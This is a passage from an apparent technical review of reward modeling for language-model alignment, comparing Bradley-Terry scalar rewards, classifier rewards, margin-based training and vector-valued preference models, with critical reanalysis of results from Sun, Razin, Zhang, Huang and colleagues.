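On this view, the BT loss trains a model to predict how often one response beats another, which is more than developers need, because order consistency only requires knowing which one is better. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of the paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) draw a parallel with neural classifiers, which developers use for their accuracy even though their predicted probabilities are often too extreme.

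Nobody observes the true reward, so the argument also needs a link between agreeing with labels and agreeing with the truth. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator picks the truly better response with probability $\xi(\Delta r)$, which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the true reward gap $\Delta r$ grows, so close pairs are harder to label correctly. The BT model is the special case where $\xi$ is the logistic function.

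Their bound has two conditions. The model must agree with at least a share $1-\delta\epsilon$ of the labels, where $\delta$ is below 1 and $\epsilon$ is below 0.15. On all but a share $\kappa$ of the pairs, annotators must be right with probability at least $\sqrt{\epsilon^2+1-3\epsilon}+\epsilon$. The model then ranks at least this share of pairs as the true reward does:

$$1 - 4\epsilon - \kappa - \delta$$

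The bound is too loose to use in practice. Suppose a model agrees with 99% of the labels, and annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on all but 5% of the pairs. With the most favorable choice of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ (0.05 and 0.2), the bound guarantees that the model ranks at least 55% of pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. If 5% of labels are wrong, even a perfect ranking agrees with only 95% of them, and the guarantee falls to 11% at best.

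A simpler estimate is more useful. If a share $e$ of labels is wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes, a model that agrees with a share $a$ of the labels ranks a share $p$ of pairs correctly, where

$$p = \frac{a - e}{1 - 2e}$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong and the reward model agrees with 74% of them, its true accuracy $p$ is 90%. A reward model can therefore be much more accurate than its agreement with noisy labels. This estimate is probably too high, because the model and the annotators are likely to make mistakes on the same close pairs.

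### The classifier alternative and the 12,000 runs

If only the order matters, developers can replace the BT loss with a simpler one. Sun and colleagues split each preference record into two training examples, labeling the chosen response a winner and the rejected one a loser. They then train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won. The reward is the logit, which is the logarithm of the predicted odds.

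When all responses to a prompt face the same pool of opponents, their win rates preserve the ranking, because a better response wins more often, but converting those win rates to logits doesn't recover the margins. Suppose half the opponents have a BT score of 0 and half a score of 2. Responses with scores of 0, 2 and 4 win 31%, 69% and 93% of their comparisons, which gives logits of −0.80, 0.80 and 2.61. The gaps between adjacent responses are both 2 in BT score but 1.60 and 1.81 in logits.

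Sun and colleagues compared a BT model with two such classifiers in more than 12,000 runs. The BT model and one classifier were small three-layer neural networks, and the other classifier, LightGBM, was an ensemble of decision trees. All three took embeddings as input, the lists of numbers with which Gemma 2B represents a prompt and response, and none involved fine-tuning a whole language model. The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, and the responses came from six policies: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations.

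The researchers treated an existing open reward model as the true reward and used it to generate the labels, with random errors that were more frequent on close pairs. They varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38% and the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000, and repeated each setting with five random seeds. To test each learned reward model, they generated 500 responses to each of more than 2,000 test prompts, selected the response with the highest learned reward, and measured how far its true reward exceeded that of the unaided policy.

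The classifiers generally selected better responses than the BT model. They did so at every dataset size, and their results deteriorated less as the labels got worse. The BT model was better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. A developer with noisy labels therefore has reason to try a classifier, and the BT loss is not the only way to get a good ranking.

Every model in the study by Sun and colleagues returns one number per response, so the study compares ways of training scalar rewards and doesn't test them against pairwise models. The true reward was also a scalar, so the true preferences could not be cyclic. Every run ended in best-of-500 selection, which depends only on the ranking. Sun and colleagues left out PPO because it would have required fine-tuning a language model for every setting. Their results are therefore no evidence that a ranking is enough for reinforcement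 learning.

They also found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, probably because responses to one prompt are often close in quality, so annotators make more mistakes. If the true rewards for a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and annotators follow the BT model, 67.5% of the labels are correct, compared with 84% when the standard deviation is 3.2.

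To test this, the researchers trained on the two middle-ranked responses out of ten for each prompt. Same-prompt comparisons of these close pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model. The average gap was similar for randomly chosen pairs, so the problem probably arises in ordinary datasets too.

### Where the argument holds and where it fails

Best-of-$n$ selection needs only the ranking. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with a perfect ranking is optimal for this use, because the response with the highest learned reward in any set of $n$ also has the highest true reward.

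Real reward models make mistakes, however, and how much true reward a mistake loses depends on the true margins. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 10, and one model swaps the two worst while another swaps the two best. Both rank five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%. But choosing the top-ranked response yields a true reward of 10 with the first model and only 2 with the second.

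Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, which depends on the margins between responses even when their ranking is perfect. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always gives B averages 1, which is better than the 0.8 averaged by a policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. Raising C's reward to 10 is a monotone transformation, so the ranking of the responses stays the same, but the second policy now averages 4 and becomes the better one.

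Without restrictions, the optimal policy gives C every time under either reward. In practice, training stops short of that optimum because the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model and developers usually train for only a few passes over the data. The same weights also serve every prompt, so an improvement on one prompt may make another worse, and the margins determine whether that trade raises the average reward.

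The effect of the KL penalty can be calculated. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A margin of $m$ between two responses therefore multiplies the odds between them by $e^{m/\beta}$. The table shows the optimal policy when the reference model gives A, B and C equally often.

| Rewards of A, B, C | $\beta$ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
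|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | Under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 6.87 | 15.5% | 18.0% | 66.5% |

In the last row, a larger $\beta$ brings C's share back to 66.5%. But B, which was almost three times as likely as A in the first row, is now only slightly more likely. Adjusting $\beta$ can correct a reward's overall scale but not the relative sizes of the gaps.

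Margins matter even more if the reference model rarely gives the best response. Suppose it gives C 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives C 3.9% of the time if the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and 99.2% of the time if they are 0, 1 and 10.

GRPO's advantages also depend on this shape:

| Rewards of A, B, C | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
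|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1.5 | −1.34 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| 0, 1, 2 | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 10 | −0.82 | −0.59 | 1.41 |

The ranking is the same in all three rows, but GRPO gives B a positive advantage in the first, zero in the second, and a negative one in the third. The order alone determines the update only if the developer replaces the scores with values whose spacing is fixed in advance, such as ranks within the group or counts of pairwise wins.

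### How low reward variance slows training

These examples show that margins can change the result of training. Razin and colleagues studied how they change its speed. They measure the spread of a reward over the responses that the current policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

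This reward variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses. It is low when the reward model gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Even a reward model that ranks responses perfectly can have arbitrarily low variance, because the differences between its scores can be arbitrarily small.

Their main theorem gives a minimum time for training to raise the expected reward by a chosen amount. If $V$ is the average reward variance of the initial policy over the training prompts, then

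$$t \geq c\, V^{-1/3}$$

where $c$ depends on the desired increase, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how strongly changes in the weights affect the policy's output. A thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to increases in the true reward as well as in the learned one, however accurate the reward model is.

Policy-gradient algorithms change the probability of a response according to how far its reward lies above or below the average. If all the likely responses score close to the average, the changes are small. Razin and colleagues proved that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient, which rules out a slow start followed by rapid acceleration. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few samples.

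A second theorem shows that, for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which raising the true reward takes arbitrarily long, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but raises the true reward quickly. The inaccurate model gives a high reward to one good response and a low reward to all the others, whose order it gets wrong, so the policy learns to give the good response. With 1,000 possible responses, this model's accuracy can be as low as 0.2%.

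This is an existence result, proved for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each response. It does not imply that policies usually train slowly with accurate reward models. At almost any level of accuracy, policies train quickly with some reward models and slowly with others.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used it as the initial policy. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They then trained five scalar reward models with the BT loss, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy rather than from the UltraFeedback dataset.

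They made a sixth reward from ArmoRM by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This compressed reward still ranks every pair of responses to the same prompt correctly. They also trained a policy on the true reward. Before training, they put all the rewards on the same overall scale. In the table, on-policy accuracy is accuracy on pairs of the initial policy's responses.

| Reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
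|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even training on the uncompressed true reward was slower than training on the best learned reward for the first couple of epochs. After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. For accuracy, the correlation was −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

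The negative correlations need care because the compressed reward strongly affects them. Reward variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained models identically, so across those models the two measures have the same rank correlation with any outcome. They differ only in where they rank the compressed reward, the artificial sixth. For ordinary reward models, the experiment therefore supports measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses as much as it supports measuring variance. Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses, which is closer to what benchmarks measure, ranks the five models in nearly the opposite order.

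Whether margins matter also depends on the training algorithm. Razin and colleagues used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. They sampled two responses per prompt, so each response's advantage was its reward minus the other's. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by 0.001 shrinks the advantages by the same factor, and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt.

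GRPO would give the better of two responses an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between their rewards, unless the gap were so small that the constant in the denominator dominated, so it would largely undo this compression. The experiment therefore demonstrates a weakness of algorithms that preserve the size of rewards, and GRPO may not be as slow.

Scaling up all the rewards does not reliably help. With few samples per prompt, noise can dominate the estimated gradient, and scaling amplifies the noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling did not change the pattern. They suggest sampling more responses per prompt or training the reward model to produce larger margins.

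High reward variance doesn't make up for low accuracy either. In another experiment, the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest score but the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own reward, but not in the true reward. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, as the theory predicts, because a reward model can separate one policy's likely responses well and another's poorly. The researchers repeated this experiment with GRPO and report that the theory's implications also apply there.

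Accuracy also becomes more important as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall, as the policy learns to exploit the model's errors. A reward model that improves the policy quickly but is inaccurate may therefore be the better choice only for short training runs. More accurate models usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the initial policy.

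### Training a model to produce better margins

Developers can also try to train the margins directly. The usual method is to subtract a required margin $m$ inside the BT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 with no required margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training with the margin therefore pushes the model harder to widen the gap. Developers usually derive the margin $m$ from numerical ratings, but annotators who agree on which response is better often disagree on the ratings.

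*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ratings with another comparison. An annotator sees two preference records and decides which shows the stronger preference. The model's current gap on the weaker record then becomes the required margin for the stronger one.

The researchers tested the idea in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward of a response, so the trained policy can rank responses as well as write them. They could therefore measure both abilities in the same model.

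The main experiment used UltraFeedback's scores to decide which preferences were stronger. An "iterative" version compares every record with two weaker ones, so weak and strong preferences get equal attention. A "random" version pairs records at random, so strong preferences are more often the stronger record in a pair and have more influence on training. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B, with win rates against plain DPO determined by another reward model, UltraRM.

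| Training method | Ranking accuracy | Correlation with true margins | Win rate against plain DPO | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 0.29 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Margin from UltraFeedback scores | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss multiplied by the score gap | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Comparisons of records, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
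| Comparisons of records, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The iterative version ranked almost nine percentage points more pairs correctly than the random one, but its policy produced worse responses. The iterative version gained accuracy on weak preferences but lost it on strong ones. As in the example with four responses, it matters which pairs a model gets wrong. The correlation with true margins was also lowest for the iterative version and highest for the random one.

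The researchers found a similar mismatch when they trained on 5,000 records and asked GPT-4.1-mini to compare the preferences. Multiplying the loss by the score gap gave the highest accuracy, 64.0%, but a win rate of only 50.7%. The random version had an accuracy of 63.0% and a win rate of 62.2%.

This evidence bears only indirectly on reward models. In DPO, the same weights rank and generate responses, so the experiment does not show how a separate reward model with better margins would train a policy. UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback, the source of the training preferences, and it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of comparisons.

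The random version changes both the margins and the influence of strong preferences, so it is harder to say why it works. Extra weight on strong preferences probably doesn't fully explain it, because multiplying the loss by the score gap also adds such weight and helped little. For separate reward models, margin terms have a mixed record. Chittepu and colleagues note that the margin term in Llama 2's training made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, particularly on clearly different responses, though Meta later dropped the term.

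### Order, margins and calibrated probabilities

Correct order, useful margins and calibrated probabilities are different properties, though people often treat them as one when arguing about whether a reward is good enough. A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, the favored response should win 70% of the time among all pairs where the model gives it a 70% chance of winning.

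A reward model can rank responses correctly without being calibrated. Multiplying every BT score by three changes a predicted 73% to 95%, but the ranking and the GRPO advantages stay the same, and tripling $\beta$ restores the KL-penalized optimum. Conversely, a model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair. This is perfectly calibrated if the responses appear in random order, but the model ranks nothing and its rewards have zero variance.

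Calibrated probabilities do not guarantee useful margins either, because a BT margin measures how consistently people prefer one response, not how much better it is. Suppose two answers differ only by a typo, and 95% of annotators prefer the one without it. In another pair, one answer gives a dangerous drug dose, but the mistake is hard to spot and only 60% of annotators prefer the correct answer. Calibrated BT scores would differ by 2.9 in the first pair and 0.4 in the second. A policy trained on these scores would gain about seven times as much reward from removing the typo as from correcting the dose.

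BT margins are also hardest to estimate when one response is clearly better, and these large margins have the most influence on reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a neural network trained with the BT loss recovers the true margins as the data grows. But their error bound for a margin contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is close to the probability that one response wins. That factor is 4 when $p$ is 50% and about 101 when it is 99%. Raising the win probability from 50% to 51% changes the margin by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70.

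The table lists what each use of a reward requires.

| Use of the reward | Order | Margins | Calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Must be right at the top | Not needed | Not needed |
| KL-penalized training with PPO or RLOO | Needed | Shape and scale matter, but $\beta$ can offset the scale | Not needed |
| GRPO | Needed | Shape matters, scale within the group does not | Not needed |
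| GRPO on ranks within the group | Needed | Fixed by the ranks | Not needed |
| Maximizing the predicted chance of winning, as in Nash learning | Needed | Matter through the probabilities | Needed |
| Sending uncertain pairs to a human | Not enough by itself | Matter through the probabilities | Needed |

A scalar reward can meet these requirements, since one number per response can represent any margins. But the requirements affect how a developer should choose between a scalar and a pairwise model. A pairwise model's higher accuracy may come mostly from pairs with weak preferences. Converting its predictions into rewards also creates new margins that need checking.

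A developer can check a reward model's ranking and margins before starting reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses from the initial policy for each of 500 training prompts. With a similar sample, the developer can label some of the pairs, measure accuracy separately for strong and weak preferences, and calculate the reward variance for each prompt. Prompts with almost no variance are worth inspecting. If the responses are equally good, there is little to learn from them, and GRPO would turn small scoring errors into full-sized advantages. If they differ in quality, the reward model is failing to separate them, and the developer can collect more comparisons of such responses before training the policy.

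## Testing scalar rewards against vector-based preference models

If preference cycles matter in practice, a model that can represent them should predict preferences better than a scalar model with the same base model and training data. General preference models (GPMs) make this a fair test because they take the same input as a scalar model and differ mainly in their output.

### How a GPM compares responses

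Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replaced the scalar head with one that outputs $2k$ numbers for each response. The numbers form $k$ pairs, and each pair is a point in a plane. If response $A$ has coordinates $(a_{l1}, a_{l2})$ in plane $l$ and response $B$ has $(b_{l1}, b_{l2})$, the model compares them with

$$s(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{l1} b_{l2} - a_{l2} b_{l1}\big), \qquad P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(A \succ B \mid x)\big)$$

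Swapping the responses changes the sign of $s$, so the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the model has no position bias. The weights $\lambda_l(x)$ come from a small layer that takes only the prompt as input. One plane might therefore count more for a history question than for a poem, although no one specifies what each plane should represent.

Zhang and colleagues also scale each vector to length 1. With a single plane, every response is then a point on a circle, and the score is the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. This is enough to represent rock-paper-scissors:

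| Response | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Scissors | 120° | (−0.50, 0.87) |
| Paper | 240° | (−0.50, −0.87) |

Rock scores $1 \times 0.87 - 0 \times (-0.50) = 0.87$ against scissors, and scissors against paper and paper against rock give the same score. With a weight of 1, the first move in each pair wins 70% of the time, and a weight of 5 raises this to 99%.

The BT model is a special case of the vector model. If every response has the vector $(r, 1)$ and the weight is 1, the score is $r_A - r_B$. Vectors of length 1 can only approximate this, by placing all the responses on a narrow arc, where the sine of an angle is almost proportional to the angle. A wider arc distorts the margins. Responses at 0°, 75° and 150° are in a consistent order, but the best scores 0.97 against the middle one and 0.50 against the worst.

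With enough planes, a GPM can fit any pattern of preferences. Zhang and colleagues prove that $2n$ numbers per response are enough for $n$ responses.

### A response that beats a whole cycle

One response may beat every member of a preference cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a GPM with one plane cannot represent this. Such a model places responses on a circle, where each response beats only those less than 180° ahead of it. The members of the cycle would therefore all have to lie in the same half of the circle, but responses in one half have a consistent order and cannot form a cycle.

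A second plane solves the problem. Rock, scissors and paper stay where they are in the first plane, and all three are at (1, 0) in the second. A new response is at (0, 0) in the first plane and (0, −1) in the second. The second plane adds zero to the scores among the original three, so their cycle remains, and the new response beats each of them with a score of 1. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 changes the sizes of these scores but not which response wins.

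Huang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, however many planes a GPM has, there is some cycle for which it cannot represent a response that beats every member. Their proof first fixes the vectors of the cycle's members, with the same angles in every plane, and then looks for a vector for the winner. But training can adjust all the vectors together, and the two-plane construction works for cycles of any length. The limitation therefore applies only to GPMs with one plane.

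Their hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) adds a scalar reward to the vector comparison:

$$s_{\mathrm{HRC}}(A \succ B) = r(A) - r(B) + s_{\mathrm{GPM}}(A \succ B)$$

In HRC, an overall winner can have a high scalar reward. HRC is a GPM with an extra plane containing $(r, 1)$, so a large enough GPM can represent anything HRC can. But HRC may make clear winners easier to learn.

Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four responses per prompt, where preferences among three formed a cycle and the fourth was preferred to all three. HRC learned to pick the winner sooner than a GPM with four numbers per response and ended with higher accuracy. A GPM with two numbers per response failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the theory. A scalar model can get at most five of the six pairs right on such data.

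### Artificial cycles

Zhang and colleagues built their own preference cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates each response for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses where, for example, A was more honest than B, B was more helpful than C, and C was more honest than A. They then labeled each pair by the criterion that continued the cycle. The four datasets used different combinations of criteria and had between 216 and 363 examples each.

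After 50 passes over this data, a GPM built on Gemma-2B reached 100% accuracy on every dataset. The BT model reached 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%, all below two-thirds, the maximum for a scalar reward on a three-way cycle. Three of the four figures are closer to that maximum than to 50%, although Zhang and colleagues describe the results as random guessing.

The result confirms that a language model with a vector output can learn cycles. But the researchers measured accuracy on the training dataset, using different comparison pairs, so the result does not show that a GPM can predict cycles on new prompts. The cycles exist only because the criterion changes from pair to pair. An annotator who always weighed honesty against helpfulness in the same way would not produce them.

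Zhang and colleagues argue that cycles also occur under fixed criteria, and they give two examples from UltraFeedback. In each, they explain why some evaluators might prefer A to B, others B to C, and others C to A. They report no votes from evaluators, and the ratings do not form a cycle. If a response wins a pair by being rated higher on more of the four criteria, C beats both A and B in the first example, while A and B tie. In the second, B and C tie and both beat A.

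### Ordinary preferences: RewardBench

The more useful test uses ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues trained BT models and GPMs on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, using Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as base models. Huang and colleagues later trained both kinds of model again, along with HRC, and reported new RewardBench scores in an appendix. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "2+1" means a two-number vector plus a scalar.

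| Model | Gemma-2B, first test | Gemma-2B, re-run | Llama-3.1-8B, first test | Llama-3.1-8B, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 74.85 | 79.76 | 90.56 | 90.46 |
| GPM, 2 numbers | 80.33 | 80.99 | 91.37 | 91.14 |
| GPM, 4 numbers | 80.43 | 80.79 | 91.60 | 91.08 |
| GPM, 6 numbers | 82.29 | – | 91.86 | – |
| GPM, 8 numbers | 81.00 | – | 91.90 | – |
| HRC, 2+1 numbers | – | 82.20 | – | 91.84 |
| HRC, 4+1 numbers | – | 81.78 | – | 91.99 |

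On Gemma-2B, the best GPM beat the BT model by 7.44 points in the first test but by only 1.23 points in the re-run. The GPM scores barely changed, but the BT score rose by almost five points, and its accuracy on the chat section rose from 67.3% to 81.6%. Most of the original gap therefore came from a weak BT baseline.

The loss function may explain part of this. The score between two vectors of length 1 is small, so both teams multiplied GPM scores by ten in the loss. Huang and colleagues also multiplied BT score differences by ten, but Zhang and colleagues list the factor only for the GPM. The other main settings, including the learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, were the same.

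The remaining gaps are close to what chance could produce. RewardBench has 2,984 pairs according to *Beyond Rubrics*, but its four sections count equally in the average, and the chat section has only 358 pairs. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ pairs right, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Combining the sections gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for the difference between two Gemma-2B models and 0.9 for two Llama-3.1-8B models. The GPM's lead in the re-run is about one standard error on Gemma-2B and less than one on Llama-3.1-8B. HRC's leads over BT, 2.44 and 1.53 points, are about two standard errors or just under.

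These standard errors treat the two models' mistakes as independent. But both models answer the same questions and probably make many of the same mistakes, so the true standard errors are smaller. How much smaller depends on how often the models disagree, which cannot be calculated from the averages.

Sampling error also doesn't include variation between training runs, and neither team reports repeated runs with different random seeds. Zhang and colleagues' ablations, which removed the prompt weights or the length-1 constraint, give some idea of this variation. Their 16 GPM variants on Llama-3.1-8B scored between 90.18 and 91.90, a wider spread than the 1.34-point lead in the first test, and three of them scored below the BT model.

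The headline figures also use the vector size that scored best on RewardBench, which favors the GPM because the BT model had only one variant. Averaging all 16 GPM variants removes this bias and gives 91.03 on Llama-3.1-8B, about half a point above the BT score from either test. On Gemma-2B the average is 81.05, which is 1.3 points above the BT score from the re-run, and all 16 variants beat that score. A small advantage for the GPM on the smaller model is therefore plausible.

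### RewardBench 2 and the Ties domain

On RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues found almost no difference between BT and GPM on Llama-3.1-8B. BT scored 70.10, and the GPM scored 70.08 with two numbers and 69.69 with four. HRC reached 70.95. The prompt counts in the table come from Malik and colleagues, and the last column gives the difference between HRC and BT as a number of prompts.

| Domain | Prompts | BT | GPM, 2 numbers | HRC, 2+1 numbers | HRC's lead over BT, in prompts |
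|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 64.63 | 66.53 | 68.42 | 18 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 34.38 | 33.75 | 35.00 | 1 |
| Math | 183 | 64.48 | 62.30 | 60.11 | −8 |
| Safety | 450 | 92.67 | 92.22 | 92.89 | 1 |
| Focus | 495 | 90.91 | 94.14 | 94.75 | 19 |
| Ties | 102 | 73.53 | 71.57 | 74.51 | 1 |
| Average | – | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 | – |

Huang and colleagues cite the Ties result as evidence that HRC handles equally good answers better, but the improvement is one prompt out of 102, from 75 (73.53%) to 76 (74.51%). On Gemma-2B it is two prompts, from 38 to 40. All their Ties scores correspond to whole numbers of prompts, which suggests that they counted only whether the right answers ranked above the wrong ones. The official score also tests the gaps between rewards, which is the part most relevant to handling ties.

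HRC's 0.85-point lead in the average is half the 1.7-point standard error for two independent models. If the models disagreed on only 10% of prompts in each domain, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, still slightly more than the lead. But HRC gets 32 more of the 1,865 prompts right, mostly in Factuality and Focus, and the average understates this because it gives the small Math domain as much weight as the large ones.

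The ablations suggest a similar amount of noise. Removing the length-1 constraint lowered HRC's average by 0.97 points with 2+1 numbers but raised it by 0.58 points with 4+1, to 71.25, which is higher than either full version of HRC scored.

By comparison, two scalar models from Skywork, both built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 73.1 and 84.1 on RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' tests. The 11-point difference probably comes mostly from the training data. A developer choosing between improving the data and replacing the scalar output should expect a much larger gain from improving the data.

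### Policies trained with a GPM

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with each reward model, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used two self-play methods, SPPO and their own GPO, in which the policy learns from comparisons among its own responses. The two methods, two reward model sizes and three rounds of training give 12 matched comparisons between BT and GPM. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results after the third round, judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

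| Reward model size and method | Win rate, BT | Win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, BT | Length-controlled, GPM | Average tokens, BT | Average tokens, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12 | 45.61 | 40.01 | 36.06 | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20 | 48.25 | 42.21 | 37.74 | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92 | 41.64 | 42.55 | 39.45 | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56 | 41.54 | 40.37 | 38.98 | 1,969 | 3,249 |

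The GPM has the higher uncorrected win rate in all 12 comparisons, but its policies also wrote longer responses in all 12. BT has the higher length-controlled win rate in ten. The two exceptions are from the first round, before the lengths had diverged as far. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, BT has the higher length-controlled win rate in eight of the 12 comparisons, including all four after the third round.

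On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten, BT also leads in eight of 12 comparisons. These include all six with the 8B reward models, even though the 8B GPM was more accurate than the BT model on RewardBench.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a GPM may score thorough answers higher because they address several needs at once. If so, some of the extra length is useful and the correction is too harsh. The results fit equally well with a GPM that rewards length for its own sake, which is hard to rule out given the average of 3,249 tokens in the last row.

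To shorten responses, the researchers tried a version of GPO that normalizes each update by response length. After one round with the 2B reward models, the length-controlled rates were nearly equal, at 45.55% for GPM and 45.51% for BT. The GPM policy's responses were still 8% longer.

The 12 comparisons are not independent, because each round continues from the one before and the same four reward models supply all the rewards, so they are weak evidence that BT is better. But they give a developer no reason to expect better policies from a GPM after accounting for length.

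### Policies trained with HRC

Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy. They also tested DSPPO, a version of SPPO that changes the balance between HRC's scalar and vector parts from round to round. The table shows results after the third round. GPT-4o-mini judged AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the first version of Arena-Hard.

| Reward model size | Reward and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average tokens | Arena-Hard win rate |
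|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | BT, SPPO | 40.08 | 2,049 | 40.9 |
| 2B | GPM, SPPO | 40.25 | 2,168 | 42.1 |
| 2B | HRC, SPPO | 43.00 | 2,191 | 43.6 |
| 2B | HRC, DSPPO | 44.75 | 2,111 | 46.8 |
| 8B | BT, SPPO | 40.56 | 2,165 | 43.7 |
| 8B | GPM, SPPO | 41.14 | 2,210 | 41.2 |
| 8B | HRC, SPPO | 40.62 | 2,245 | 44.6 |
| 8B | HRC, DSPPO | 41.90 | 2,171 | 44.7 |

The headline result, 44.75% against 40.08%, compares policies that differ in both reward model and training method. When both policies are trained with SPPO, HRC leads BT in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.9 points with the 2B reward models and by 0.06 points with the 8B ones. On Arena-Hard, the leads are 2.7 points with the 2B models and 0.9 points with the 8B ones. The standard error of the difference between two independent policies is up to 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, and up to about 3 points on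 Arena-Hard, which has 500.

Huang and colleagues say that GPM-based training tends to produce longer responses and that HRC with DSPPO avoids this. HRC with DSPPO does produce shorter responses than the GPM policy, but they are longer than the BT policy's. With plain SPPO, HRC produces the longest responses of all. The Arena-Hard win rates are not adjusted for length, so length may account for some of HRC's lead there.

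They repeated the AlpacaEval comparison for the 8B reward models with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini as judges. HRC with DSPPO came first both times, followed by GPM and then BT. It led BT by 0.9 points with GPT-4.1 and 3.1 points with GPT-5-mini, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one judge. They also tested a larger policy, Gemma-2-9B, where HRC with DSPPO reached 52.2% and BT with SPPO reached 48.8%. Neither test separates the effect of HRC from that of DSPPO.

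### Do the gains come from cycles?

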